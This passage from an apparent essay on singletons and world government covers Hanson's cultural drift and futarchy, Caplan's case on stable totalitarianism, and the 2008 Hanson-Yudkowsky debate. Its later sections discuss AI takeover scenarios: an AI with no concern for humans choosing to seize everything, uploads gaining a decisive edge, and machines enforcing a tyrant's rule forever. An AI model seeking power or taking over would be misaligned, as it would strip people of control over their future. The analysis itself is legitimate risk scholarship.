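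The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, so the environment changes much faster than it did then. The peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national cultures, and then to what Hanson calls a single "elite world monoculture". Because of peace and prosperity, cultures hardly ever die. Business methods and technology still improve, because individual firms can try new ones and go bankrupt. But norms such as the proper age to marry or how much schooling is enough are hard for anyone to change alone, and Hanson believes that many of them have been drifting in harmful directions for over a century. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he adds that the shared culture has also weakened competition between nations and between firms by making people more sceptical of both.

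This is another form of the common cause in the ten-state example. Bostrom's divided world fails as a whole because competition pushes every state the same way, and Hanson's because elites in every state copy one another. The states remain formally independent, with their own armies and parliaments, but they have largely lost the protection that independence is supposed to give. Hanson had already described something like this in the essay on rot, where he noted that national officials are reluctant to depart far from a global consensus on matters such as medicine, finance and nuclear power. The result comes close to Bostrom's singleton of shared values, but it lacks the power to suppress threats to itself.

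The evidence for drift is uneven. Falling birth rates are the strongest evidence, because a culture whose members do not replace themselves must either convert outsiders or shrink. Hanson also mentions mental illness, drug addiction, complicated laws and excessive spending on education and medicine, but each has several competing explanations. It is also hard to say what the adaptive level of spending on schools would be. He claims that neighbours quickly replaced failing peasant cultures, but this describes how selection ought to have worked, and he gives no figures for how often it happened.

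Hanson expects population and the economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups that keep to themselves and have many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim, would eventually dominate. They have been doubling about every twenty years, and at that rate a group of one million would pass eight billion after thirteen doublings, or 260 years. He thinks they would then build a rich, peaceful monoculture, and the process would start again.

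Bostrom fears that selection will eliminate the traits that make life worth living, whereas Hanson fears that without selection, societies will lose the traits that keep them in existence. He points out that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything else. A singleton could be less efficient than a competitor would be and still survive, but not if its population kept shrinking indefinitely. A world government that noticed the problem in time might therefore keep births up without giving up art or leisure.

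Hanson doubts that it would. He finds none of the remedies attractive. Breaking the world into many small, insular groups would help, but it would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. Reviving poverty, war and disease would have obvious drawbacks. Artificial intelligences and uploads, which he calls ems, would probably earn subsistence wages and compete fiercely, but they would add to cultural selection only if they were free to develop their own cultures.

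The remedy he finds most promising, better government, also worries him. He invented futarchy, in which people vote on measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* he admits that if futarchy works as well as he hopes, the world will probably get a lot more government. He thinks weak government may have been a big reason the past had so much competition and cultural evolution. Stronger government would make some places adapt much better and others much worse, depending on the goals they set. He expects this variation to be useful in the long run because successful places could replace the others, though the transition might be painful. A single world government would set one set of goals for everyone, leaving no variation to select from.

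In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson describes the case that troubles him most, a world futarchy. He writes that existing forms of government seem to lack the competence and legitimacy to run the world for long, but that a futarchy might manage it. If people gave it the goal of lasting as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might prevent rivals from arising as the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. This combines the two objections from 2005, because one badly chosen goal dooms everyone and the absence of rivals keeps anyone from finding out in time. He thinks the same system might prevent the collapse if its goal were one that a collapsing civilisation could not meet, such as an achievement centuries away.

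Several of Hanson's readers thought the danger remote. One argued on Overcoming Bias that the bodies most often seen as forerunners of a world government, including the United Nations and the World Trade Organization, were getting weaker. Another expected factions to form inside any world government, and stagnation to cause resentment and eventually revolution, because people would have no other way out. Revolution would be a sixth way of repairing a failed government and would not require neighbouring states, but it would have to succeed against an authority that by definition can suppress internal threats.

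In October 2026 Hanson was still looking for a way to restore selection without the suffering that used to come with it. He introduced a post called "Directed Culture Trials" by warning that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way to adapt other than through mass death and fragmentation.

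## 2005 to 2008: a totalitarian world government that never falls

Bostrom ended the 2004 paper by warning that a singleton might let an oppressive regime "become global and permanent". No oppressive regime in history has been permanent, though a few wanted to rule the world. A world tyranny that collapsed after seventy years would be terrible, but people could recover from it. One that never collapsed would be an existential disaster by Bostrom's own definition, so the strength of the warning depends on how long a tyranny could last. At the end of his 2005 note, Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and similar technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, and it would apply to good singletons as well as bad ones.

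The economist Bryan Caplan worked out how a totalitarian world government might stay in power forever. He posted a preview on Econlib in October 2005, and the full chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", came out three years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), alongside chapters on asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology, most of them by natural scientists.

### What totalitarian rulers want

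Caplan reserves the word "totalitarian" for governments that try to change human nature. The Soviet, Nazi and Maoist rulers wanted to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of the state, and he argues that their methods followed from this goal. People do not want to change radically, so rulers have to threaten them, and the threats are credible only if the rulers carry them out on a massive scale. Some people still resist, and others cannot comply even if they want to, such as aristocrats, who cannot change the class they were born into. The regimes built special prisons for these people or turned to mass murder.

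The historian Richard Pipes lists the features that totalitarian regimes share: an official ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, police terror, control of communications and the armed forces, and a centrally run economy. Caplan thinks they all follow from a single goal. Control of the economy, for instance, gives the party resources, weakens rival centres of power and makes citizens depend on the state for their living.

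Caplan puts the civilian deaths at more than 100 million, including about 20 million under the Soviets, 25 million under the Nazis and 65 million in Maoist China. His figures for the communist countries come largely from *The Black Book of Communism*, and two of its contributors, Nicolas Werth and Jean-Louis Margolin, objected that its editor had pushed the total too high. Caplan's argument does not need an exact total. His more important claim is that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to keep power, while most of it served the attempt to remake people. A regime can therefore stop trying to remake people and still keep power. Caplan says this usually happens, because the founders tend to be sincere and their successors care more about staying in control.

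Totalitarian rule also makes other disasters more likely. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. When power is concentrated in one man, his quirks can decide the fate of millions, and his subordinates are afraid to bring him bad news because a warning sounds like dissent. But Stalin got nuclear weapons quickly by giving them priority over everything else in the economy. A totalitarian singleton would probably overlook more dangers than a free society, but it could devote enormous resources to those its leader took seriously.

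### Inherent or accidental

The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and Caplan asks whether this was "inherent or accidental". If the system itself made them fail, a totalitarian world government would fail too. There are very few cases to judge by, and the Soviet bloc's collapse counts as roughly one because its members fell together. Caplan nevertheless thinks most of the evidence suggests that the regimes' short lives were accidental.

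Nazi Germany is his clearest example. Once Hitler was dictator, he faced no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed him. His generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so nobody forced him into the war. If he had been more cautious, he would probably have ruled for life, as Stalin and Mao did.

The trouble came when the leader died. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the basic structure of the state, but he killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and readmitted many of Stalin's victims to the party. He even let the anti-Stalinist novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn publish some of his work. The Soviet government, like the West, now called Stalin a tyrant, which demoralised loyal communists everywhere. Khrushchev's colleagues later removed him and stopped public talk of the party's "mistakes". But they were getting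 old, and reliable veterans of the Stalin years became harder to find. In 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, as leader. His moderate reforms escalated, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed.

China changed course even faster. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping had in effect returned farming to private hands and made Maoist ideology much less important in daily life. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan no longer counts it as totalitarian.

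Caplan rejects the popular explanation that the Soviet and Chinese systems changed because they did not work. They were most secure when they performed worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. The Politburo could have avoided such leaders by considering only hard-liners for the top job, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

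This probably gives too little weight to economics. Soviet growth slowed in the 1970s, the oil price collapsed soon after Gorbachev took over, and the war in Afghanistan and the arms race were expensive. The men who picked Gorbachev had reasons to want someone energetic. But most of these problems mattered because the Soviet Union had rivals, which are the main part of Caplan's explanation.

### The pressure from free neighbours

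In George Orwell's *1984*, a forbidden book lists four ways a ruling group can lose power: outsiders conquer it, the masses revolt against its misrule, a strong and discontented middle group appears, or it loses its self-confidence and willingness to govern. Caplan is mainly interested in the loss of confidence. Totalitarian states existed alongside freer countries whose people were obviously richer and happier. The regimes could limit contact with foreigners, but news leaked in, and senior officials were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves. Many of these officials lost faith in their own system.

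Caplan describes a "totalitarian dilemma". A regime that opens up exposes its future leaders to demoralising comparisons with other countries. One that cuts itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, cannot borrow new ideas from abroad, and totalitarian economies are bad at producing their own. It falls further behind until other countries can remove it at little risk to themselves.

A totalitarian world government would have no such dilemma. Its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better. It would have nobody to borrow ideas from, but it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even make the regime safer, because a ruler can follow the rule "avoid all change" more reliably than the rule "avoid all change that might endanger the regime", which takes judgement. His argument adds to the five outside processes of correction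 in Bostrom's 2005 note, since it means free countries can wear down a tyranny by influencing its leaders, even if they never intervene and nobody rebels.

A world of several totalitarian states would be nearly as stable. In *1984*, three of them divide the Earth and fight a perpetual war, and Orwell compares them to sheaves of corn that prop one another up. Officials who looked abroad would see the same misery as at home, and each state would only have to keep pace with two other stagnant ones. If one fell far behind, another might conquer it, bringing the world closer to a single government. Caplan thinks the main threat to this arrangement would be secession, because a new country might liberalise and make the others look bad. A multipolar world therefore protects against permanent tyranny only if at least one of its members is free.

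North Korea suggests that isolation can work for longer than Caplan expected. The state was founded in 1948, and by 2022 it had lasted as long as the Soviet Union did. It has changed leaders twice without becoming noticeably freer. Chinese support has helped it survive, and its nuclear weapons would make it risky for any foreign power to remove it. It has also kept the succession within one family. Steve Sailer, commenting on the 2005 preview at Econlib, noted that the usual weakness of a dynasty is that the founder's descendants are less formidable, and suggested that human cloning might get around this.

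### What it would take to last a thousand years

A rough calculation helps to show how much a regime would have to gain from ruling the world. It is an illustration, and the rates are not Caplan's. The Soviet Union lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991. If 74 years were the average for regimes of its kind, and the danger were the same every year, the yearly chance of collapse would be 1/74, or about 1.35%. The chance of lasting a thousand years would then be

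(1 − 1/74)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000012,

or roughly one in a million. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.07%, which is a twentyfold drop.

One regime is a very small sample. If the true average life were 2,900 years, a regime would still have a 2.5% chance of collapsing within its first 74 years, so by the usual statistical standards the Soviet case alone cannot rule out an average that long. It also cannot rule out an average of only 20 years. The other two cases suggest a shorter life, since Nazi rule lasted 12 years and Mao's lasted 27.

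If world government works by removing causes of collapse, the table shows how many it would have to remove.

| Share of the Soviet yearly risk removed | Remaining risk per year | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35% | about 1 in a million |
| Half | 0.68% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.27% | 7% |
| 90% | 0.14% | 26% |
| 95% | 0.07% | 51% |

Halving the risk of collapse would still leave the regime almost certain to fall within the thousand years. A world government would eliminate foreign conquest and comparison with other countries, but unification alone would give the regime an even chance of lasting that long only if these two factors accounted for about 95% of the risk.

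It seems doubtful that a totalitarian world government would never fall. Stalin had most of the Central Committee elected in 1934 shot, and the men around him in his last years had good reason to fear that they would be next. They did not need to see life abroad to want something safer. Officials of a totalitarian world government would have the same motive to end the terror as soon as the tyrant died. The government might also split, as the Soviet Union did into fifteen countries. Immanuel Kant had predicted in the eighteenth century that a world monarchy would turn into a despotism and then break down into anarchy, and Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, later doubted that dictatorships are very stable.

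But a government that stops terrorising its own officials may go on oppressing everybody else. Caplan says in a footnote that authoritarian governments, which want obedience but do not try to remake people, have historically been quite durable. Many make their citizens reasonably prosperous, so contact with the outside world does these governments little harm. Bostrom warned about oppressive regimes of any kind, and the one most likely to be permanent may be a world dictatorship that has mellowed just enough for its elite to be comfortable.

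### Solving the problem of succession

Caplan expects the rest of the drop to come from technology, though not from better surveillance. Orwell's telescreen, a television that watches its viewers, would make dissidents easier to find, but dissidents were never the main danger. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand a year. Sceptics inside the party ended totalitarianism, having kept their doubts to themselves until they reached the top.

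Brain scans might one day expose closet sceptics. New psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. Political outlook is partly heritable, so a regime might use genetic tests to keep people with a tendency towards critical thinking out of the party. A more ambitious regime might engineer its future citizens and raise them in state "orphanages". Caplan thinks that before long a closet sceptic would have very little chance of rising to the top. With a population this docile, the regime might hardly need violence, as in *Brave New World*.

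One of his readers at Econlib thought that selective breeding for loyalty was out of the question and that genetic engineering was very unlikely. Brain scans seem more plausible. The further reading for *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes an interview with the legal scholar Nita Farahany about neurotechnology that people already use to convict criminals and manipulate workers. A scan could still miss the most dangerous kind of reformer. Gorbachev may well have been a sincere communist who thought his reforms would strengthen the system. If so, no test for disloyalty would have detected his mistake.

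Caplan's other route to stability is to keep the leader alive. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, with no serious internal threat, and he thinks it reasonable to believe that both would still be in charge today if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. The table extends the illustration to show how much this could matter, assuming that the regime is at risk only when one leader replaces another. It gives the number of handovers in a thousand years, and the highest risk of failure per handover that still leaves the regime an even chance of surviving them all.

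| Average length of rule | Handovers in 1,000 years | Tolerable risk at each handover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, about the Soviet average | 99 | 0.7% |
| 25 years | 39 | 1.8% |
| 100 years | 9 | 7% |
| 500 years | 1 | 50% |

To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime with ordinary human leaders would have to get each succession right more than 98% of the time, and Stalin's and Mao's successors both abandoned the policies they inherited. If each leader ruled for five centuries, the regime would face only one succession and would need only a 50% chance of getting it right. This makes life extension the most powerful of the technologies Caplan discusses, and it requires no control over anyone else's mind.

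Caplan wrote about biological humans, but his argument is even stronger in Bostrom's world of uploads. Software does not age, and a dictator with backup copies in several places would be very hard to kill. Bostrom suggested that members of his victorious alliance might use mind-scanning and control over motivation to bind themselves to it permanently and verifiably. The same method would let members of a junta guarantee that none of them would ever become a reformer. The pact with a trusted copy that Bostrom described would also protect a dictator against any change of heart.

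A thousand years is also short compared with Bostrom's "permanent". A regime with an even chance of lasting a thousand years has practically no chance of lasting a million. To have an even chance of that, it would need a yearly risk of falling a thousand times lower, which no human institution has ever come near. Only a regime that had almost completely removed death, doubt and disagreement from its leadership could reach that level.

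Caplan considers an objection from the writer Peter Huber, that Orwell was wrong about technology because fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise resistance. Caplan accepts that future effects are hard to predict, and that parents might use genetic screening to avoid having the next Stalin. But he thinks technology will probably, sooner or later, provide everything a stable totalitarian regime needs. Technology that spreads forbidden news also helps only if there is an outside world for the news to come from.

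### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan ends the chapter by estimating the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He does not think anyone has definitive figures, but he wants people to state theirs so that others can compare them and everyone has to revise them as new evidence arrives.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
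|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

The number of countries affects the risk far more than regulation of the screening does. Moving from a world that stays divided into many countries to a single country multiplies the risk by 250, while regulating the screening roughly triples it.

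The 25% figure also assumes that unification has a very large effect. Even if every world government became totalitarian, a 25% chance of lasting a thousand years would require a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.14%, ten times lower than the Soviet rate. If only half became totalitarian, those would need a 50% chance of lasting that long, which would require the full twentyfold drop in yearly risk.

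Caplan's figures do not fit his statement, a few pages earlier, that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. He gives the outcome a 5% chance overall and a 25% chance if the world becomes a single country, so the chance of a single country within the period cannot be above 20%, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If "likely" means a 60% chance, the overall figure should be at least 15%. He may have had in mind a looser kind of world government, under which countries stayed formally independent, or he may have picked the numbers one at a time. Either way, readers who agree with him about the trend should probably worry more than his 5% estimate suggests.

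In August 2008 Caplan wrote on Econlib that the book as a whole had failed to scare him and that only nuclear war gave him pause. He reasoned that a sensible person does not lose sleep over a one-in-a-million threat to his own life or his family's. Such threats can still be worth studying. If a life is worth $10 million, exposing seven billion people to a one-in-a-million risk costs $70 billion, and a chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of eliminating that risk is worth $70,000. One reader objected that the end of civilisation would be bad for more than the people it killed, because it could prevent a future billions of years long. Another pointed out that many people associated with the book hoped to live much longer than usual, through life extension or by having their bodies frozen, so the distant future mattered to them personally. A permanent tyranny that began in five hundred years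 would give people little reason to worry today, but it could affect more people than any other event in history.

### Remedies that may cause the disease

Caplan's sharpest criticism is of people who worry about the other disasters in the book. He argues that totalitarian movements have always claimed that only great sacrifices can save the world from a terrible danger. Communists saw that danger in private ownership of the means of production, and Nazis saw it in the decay of the Aryan race. Extreme pessimism about the environment could become the excuse for a "Green totalitarianism". He asks people who want all countries to unite against threats to humanity to consider whether unification is the greater threat.

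Caplan thought a world government could form gradually and peacefully. The European Union had moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without any conquest, and its example might encourage others. Rival unions could eventually merge. Alternatively, governments might replace separate environmental treaties with a single one, press hold-outs to sign, and create a world agency to enforce it. Because environmental policy affects the whole economy, the agency would end up making much of its members' domestic policy. Caplan admitted that trends towards secession made world government improbable in the near future, and Britain's departure from the European Union in 2020 shows that such integration can be reversed.

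Caplan also answers Robert Wright, whose book *Nonzero* predicts and welcomes world government. Wright asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which inspectors might occasionally search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, since a world government might impose large burdens for small gains, and at worst could decay into totalitarianism with no free country left as a safety valve.

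Caplan defends inaction by comparing countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century, which often became rich through gradual growth, with those that waged total war on it, which often starved. This is a reasonable warning about communist economics, but it applies poorly to dangers that do not shrink by themselves. He concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. One of his readers at Econlib also noted that remedies differ greatly in what they require. People who watch for asteroids wanted a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers, which threatens nobody's freedom.

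Refusing to centralise also has dangers. Another reader, commenting on the Econlib preview, argued that people have often surrendered their freedom to escape chaos, as many Germans did after the turmoil of the 1920s. Herb Kahler, who favoured a planned world federation, thought that some kind of world order was inevitable and that an unplanned one would probably be an empire run for the benefit of a minority. His opponent replied that he would still slightly prefer an unplanned order, because it would take longer to arrive and he would probably not live to see it.

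Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder describe a similar dilemma in the chapter on nanotechnology in Bostrom and Cirkovic. They fear that cheap automated factories will let almost anyone obtain terrible weapons, and that governments will respond by trying to control the whole world. They see war and dictatorship as the two greatest near-term threats, and think an attempt to prevent one may bring about the other. A world authority might cause stagnation or oppression, for example by restricting access to space so tightly that nobody could settle there. A badly planned one might instead provoke a backlash, after its restrictions had left people with little experience of defending themselves. They regard even "humane" subjugation as a terminal catastrophe if it is permanent.

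In their correspondence, Bostrom objected to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present division into countries does. Caplan answered that any world government would start out democratic, because nobody could create one any other way, and that the danger was what it might become later, with no free country left outside it. Bostrom also suggested that one country or bloc might use a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence to subjugate the others. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because with modern communications nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. If he was wrong, a world tyranny could arise without a democratic stage, and his 5% estimate would leave out one of the main routes to it.

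### What carries over to a cure for selection

Caplan argues against world government in general and never discusses posthuman selection. His case rests partly on the claim that world government would have small benefits. He makes the familiar argument that competing governments let people leave bad ones and compare policies, and adds that countries can have free trade without a common government. Bostrom could agree with all of this and reply that none of it prevents a slow loss of consciousness and play.

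The worry about permanence does carry over, and it is a bigger problem for Bostrom than for Wright. A world government that exists to stop epidemics or wars could do its job for a century, dissolve, and leave the world better off. One that exists to control evolution has to last, because selection would resume as soon as it fell. Bostrom therefore wants an authority under which "no internal challenges to its constitution could arise". The totalitarian government Caplan fears has the same property. Anything that makes a good singleton reliable enough for Bostrom's purpose, such as loyal successors or rulers who do not age, would also make a bad one impossible to remove.

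Caplan and Bostrom also give opposite advice about reproduction. For new technologies Caplan recommends "freedom for individuals combined with heavy scrutiny for government". He expects that parents choosing their children's genes would have tastes about as varied as they are, and that the result would be a healthier, cleverer version of today's diverse world. Governments given that choice might start by screening out violent temperaments and end by screening for conformity. In Bostrom's scenarios, free choice leads to the disaster, and a world authority has to influence which types of mind multiply.

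That would give a government the power Caplan most wants to deny it, though in a milder form than state breeding. A tax on fast copying leaves people free to decide and only makes some decisions more expensive. A constitution might let the authority limit the number of copies without considering what the copies believe. But an official who can rule that a way of thinking does not deserve the subsidy for eudaemonic minds could easily use that power to get rid of critics.

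### Does power corrupt machines?

The historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." A singleton has nearly absolute power over its domain, and in late 2008 people debated Acton's remark in an argument about artificial intelligence.

In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson (2008) warned against treating new technologies as contests that one side must win completely. Yudkowsky replied the next day with a defence of singletons. His examples ranged from a superintelligence to a kind of operating system for the galaxy, whose master controls would answer to an 80% majority of the population. He found a world without any such power abhorrent, partly because it would allow tyranny on a smaller scale. Someone with the computing power of a whole star could create an enormous population of captive minds, torture them, and keep rescuers away. He thought slavery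 could be reliably abolished only in a future with some way of preventing people from doing certain things with their computers.

One reader suggested that a hundred concerned neighbours could threaten the torturer with powerful lasers to make him stop. Yudkowsky answered that the neighbours could not tell from the outside what was happening inside. This is a problem for people who see independent powers as the natural safeguard of liberty, because independence protects a private tyrant as well as a free community.

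Another reader, citing Lord Acton, argued that a singleton would be an absolute power however people arranged it. If one entity held that power, the entity would become corrupt, and if a group held it, the struggle to control the group would become all-important. He added that democracies can also make disastrous choices. He preferred rival powers, even with many casualties, because freedom would then at least have a chance of returning from time to time. Under a singleton, he expected a tyrant to eventually seize control of everything and freedom never to return.

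Someone replied that Acton's remark applies to humans. The reply drew on an evolutionary explanation of corruption that Yudkowsky had offered that autumn. Among human ancestors, men who used high status to take more wives and feed their own children better left more descendants. But nobody could win power by announcing such plans, and people are imperfect liars. Selection therefore favoured young rebels who sincerely believed they would rule for the good of the tribe and discovered only afterwards how much they enjoyed ruling. On this account the tendency comes from a particular evolutionary history, and a designed AI would have it only if somebody put it there. Yudkowsky acknowledged that hunter-gatherer bands seem to have been fairly egalitarian and to have given would-be chiefs little opportunity, which weakens his explanation.

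Even if the explanation is right, it exempts fewer singletons than it seems to. An upload that took over the world would have the human weakness because it would be a copy of a human mind. A committee, a parliament or a party would have it too. An AI might have no desire to dominate and still be a disaster, because power is useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky himself expected that an AI with no concern for human values would take over if it could. He illustrated its choice with a payoff of 10 for trading with humans and 1,000 for seizing everything, so the AI would not need to be corrupted to choose the second.

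Humans would also have to build the AI and decide what it should value. The reader who had quoted Acton asked why anyone should trust the founders to turn down a crown, as George Washington had done. The reply conceded that leaving out corruptibility would be the easy part, and that trusting the people who set the system up, and working out how to build it, would not be simple at all. Malevolent actors would have the strongest motive to be among the founders. The further reading for 80,000 Hours' profile of stable totalitarianism includes work by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann on reducing the long-term risks from such people.

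An incorruptible machine could also solve Caplan's problem of succession for tyrants. Stalin's orders lost their force soon after his death because the people who had to carry them out were tired of them. A machine that never tired or doubted could enforce a dead tyrant's wishes indefinitely. The lack of human weakness that makes it attractive as a benevolent ruler would then remove the last ordinary way tyrannies end.

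Another commenter argued that people who are uncertain about morality should prefer a singleton, because it can dissolve itself if it turns out to be a mistake, while nobody can recall colonists who have already set out across the galaxy. But whoever controlled the singleton would decide whether to dissolve it, and a totalitarian government would be the least likely to do so.

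## Late 2008: whether a singleton could be built without a catastrophic war

Someone would have to establish a singleton before it could protect anyone's way of life or become a permanent tyranny, and existing powers might object. Bostrom considers how one might be established in a short section of the 2004 paper called "Detour", which describes a route he hopes humanity can avoid.

### The detour and the direct route

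Bostrom imagines that if property rights fail, posthumans might steal one another's resources and, in the extreme case, fight a general war for them. He expects shifting alliances between eudaemonic agents and some of their competitors. By analogy with ecology, the less efficient type would probably still die out, as usually happens when two kinds of organism compete for one niche, but posthumans, unlike plants, can make deals.

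Posthumans' deals might also be firmer than human ones. A posthuman might let its partners scan its mind and alter its own motives so that it could never change sides. When war broke out, the coalitions would bid for uncommitted individuals, and some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the eventual winner. Nobody could defect afterwards, so these agents would be safe for good. They would have to settle their terms early, since a coalition that had already won would have no need to bid for anyone.

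Bostrom calls this route costly and risky. The combatants would spend heavily on weapons and security, many would probably die, and everyone would lose the benefits of cooperation. He also has to assume that nobody uses a doomsday weapon, which he admits is "not an innocuous supposition". The victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, so he argues that people could create one directly, with less waste.

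The direct route to a singleton reduces harm only if it is peaceful. Bostrom suggests that lie detection and better surveillance could make a singleton easier to form, that governments could work towards one deliberately, and that a series of cataclysms might persuade people that a divided world is too dangerous. In the 2005 note he adds that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at a limited world government, both grew out of world wars. Neither came close to being a singleton, even though the second followed the deadliest war in history. If it takes a catastrophe to persuade people, the direct route may involve much of the harm it was supposed to avoid.

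In the note, Bostrom also warns that creating a singleton could be costly and risky, especially if one nation or group attempted it by force in a multipolar world where its opponents had significant power. He adds that trying to prevent one could be costly and risky too. He thinks "enlightened resistance" may make a singleton less likely if the costs outweigh the benefits. He does not discuss how the two sides would behave if each thought the other was about to act.

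### Hanson on total tech wars

Hanson did discuss this, in his 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias. Their posts and some of the comments make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They mainly debated whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, but for a few days around the end of November they argued about singletons.

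Hanson opened "Total Tech Wars" with two passages that worried him. In one, Yudkowsky imagined a state that began running researchers as software just one day before anyone else. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, these uploads might reach a hundred thousand times human speed within an hour and a million times within two. The state could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was holding back a faster version. In the other, Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such technology to a private firm. Shulman also pointed out that biological humans could keep their wealth in a world of uploads only if the uploads were obedient, and that an obedient army of uploads could create a singleton by force.

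Hanson replied that a conflict of this kind depends largely on how people see it, and that a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Every new technology makes some people richer than others and leaves some worse off, so anyone can describe its arrival as a race between opponents. Anyone can then describe the race as a total war, in which the other side wants complete victory, surrender is unacceptable, and one side's gain is always the other's loss. People who believe this conclude that they must never cooperate with the enemy, must tolerate little dissent or luxury at home, and must devote everything to growing and fighting. Their rivals then have good reason to do the same.

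Such a war could begin without any shooting. The best strategy may be to grow quietly, let other powers exhaust one another, and turn everything into weapons only at the end. This makes the problem worse, because a peaceful country that is getting richer looks much like one preparing a final attack.

Uploads were the largest disruption Hanson could foresee. He thought that if scanning and modelling were ready while computers were still expensive, uploads would replace human workers gradually as computers became cheaper. If the last breakthrough in modelling came when computers were already cheap, whoever made it could suddenly become enormously rich. A winner who believed in a total war might turn that wealth into overwhelming military power. Hanson conceded that anyone with enough reason to expect powerful rivals to do this might be forced to do the same.

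But he did not think uploads themselves made a war necessary. Most conflicts in modern societies take place within a system of peace and property, where winners rarely harm others much by spending their gains. He wanted the firms that developed uploads to seek profits and depend on one another, and he asked people not to cause a war by discussing it carelessly. He added that governments have often wasted money on technology races that they wrongly thought they had to win.

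In early December he suggested a way to reduce the danger, based on the board game Imperial. Its players are bankers who lend money to the great powers before the First World War. If another country threatens one that a player controls, the player can fight or buy control of the other country. Similarly, rival projects could buy shares in one another, so that each profited if another came first. Bostrom could accept this, because powers that owned enough of one another might gradually become the "stable alliance of leading powers" that he counts as a singleton. However, the shares would be worth something only if the winner honoured them, and a winner strong enough to take over the world could cancel them.

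### Slopes and cliffs

Yudkowsky thought the phrase "total tech war" was inflammatory, and preferred "winner take all". Whether a technology was winner-take-all depended, he argued, on what discoveries were available and how much power each one gave. Yudkowsky distinguished three possibilities:

- Progress may be smooth enough that nobody can dominate the others, even if they all keep their discoveries to themselves.
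- Progress may be somewhat steep. A participant that hoards its discoveries then pulls ahead by compound growth, but if everyone shares, the leader controls only a small part of the progress.
- There may be "upward cliffs". Even after years of sharing, somebody makes the next discovery and then has at least the option of taking over the world.

He thought self-fulfilling prophecies were possible only in the second case, which probably included nanotechnology, and he placed AI in the third. If he was right, Hanson's request for more careful language could do little good in the case that worried Yudkowsky most.

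An example with invented payoffs shows how much the difference matters. Two powers must each decide whether to hold back or attempt a takeover. The table gives the payoff to one of them for each result.

| Situation | Both hold back | Only the rival attempts it | Only this power attempts it | Both attempt it and fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 100 | 0 | 90 | 20 |
| Cliff | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 20 |
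| Cliff, with a winner that shares equally | 100 | 500 | 500 | 20 |

On the slope, taking over is worth slightly less than peace, because the winner uses up resources in the conquest and loses its trading partners. Each power does best by holding back if it expects the other to do so, and by attacking if it expects an attack. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will attempt a takeover is less than one in three. This is the situation Hanson describes, in which whether the powers reassure or alarm each other can determine whether they go to war.

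On the cliff, if the winner keeps everything, attempting a takeover is the better choice whatever the rival does, so reassurance does not help. But if the winner shares equally, each power is as happy to see its rival succeed as to succeed itself, and neither would gain from a fight. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued similarly that if an AI treated its creators no better than anybody else, people outside the project would have no reason to feel that anyone was making war on them. The reader was right about the incentives, but the rival would have to believe a promise of equal treatment before the AI existed.

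### Yudkowsky's case against a world of rivals

Yudkowsky replied the next day in "Singletons Rule OK". He argued that a winner-take-all technology gives somebody the option of becoming a singleton, but that they might not take it, or might take it without hurting anyone. He also mentioned ways to deal with such a technology in advance, including binding agreements that the parties enforce by inspecting each other's source code or by continuous monitoring.

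Yudkowsky then turned to the alternative, in which many independent agents can each attack any of the others. He argued that they would all have to spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence. With no central system of property rights that could sell the universe to the highest bidder, they would also race to seize it, as in Hanson's own model of colonisation. A future that could have been full of happy and safe people would go mostly to agents who grab resources to send out seeds that grab more.

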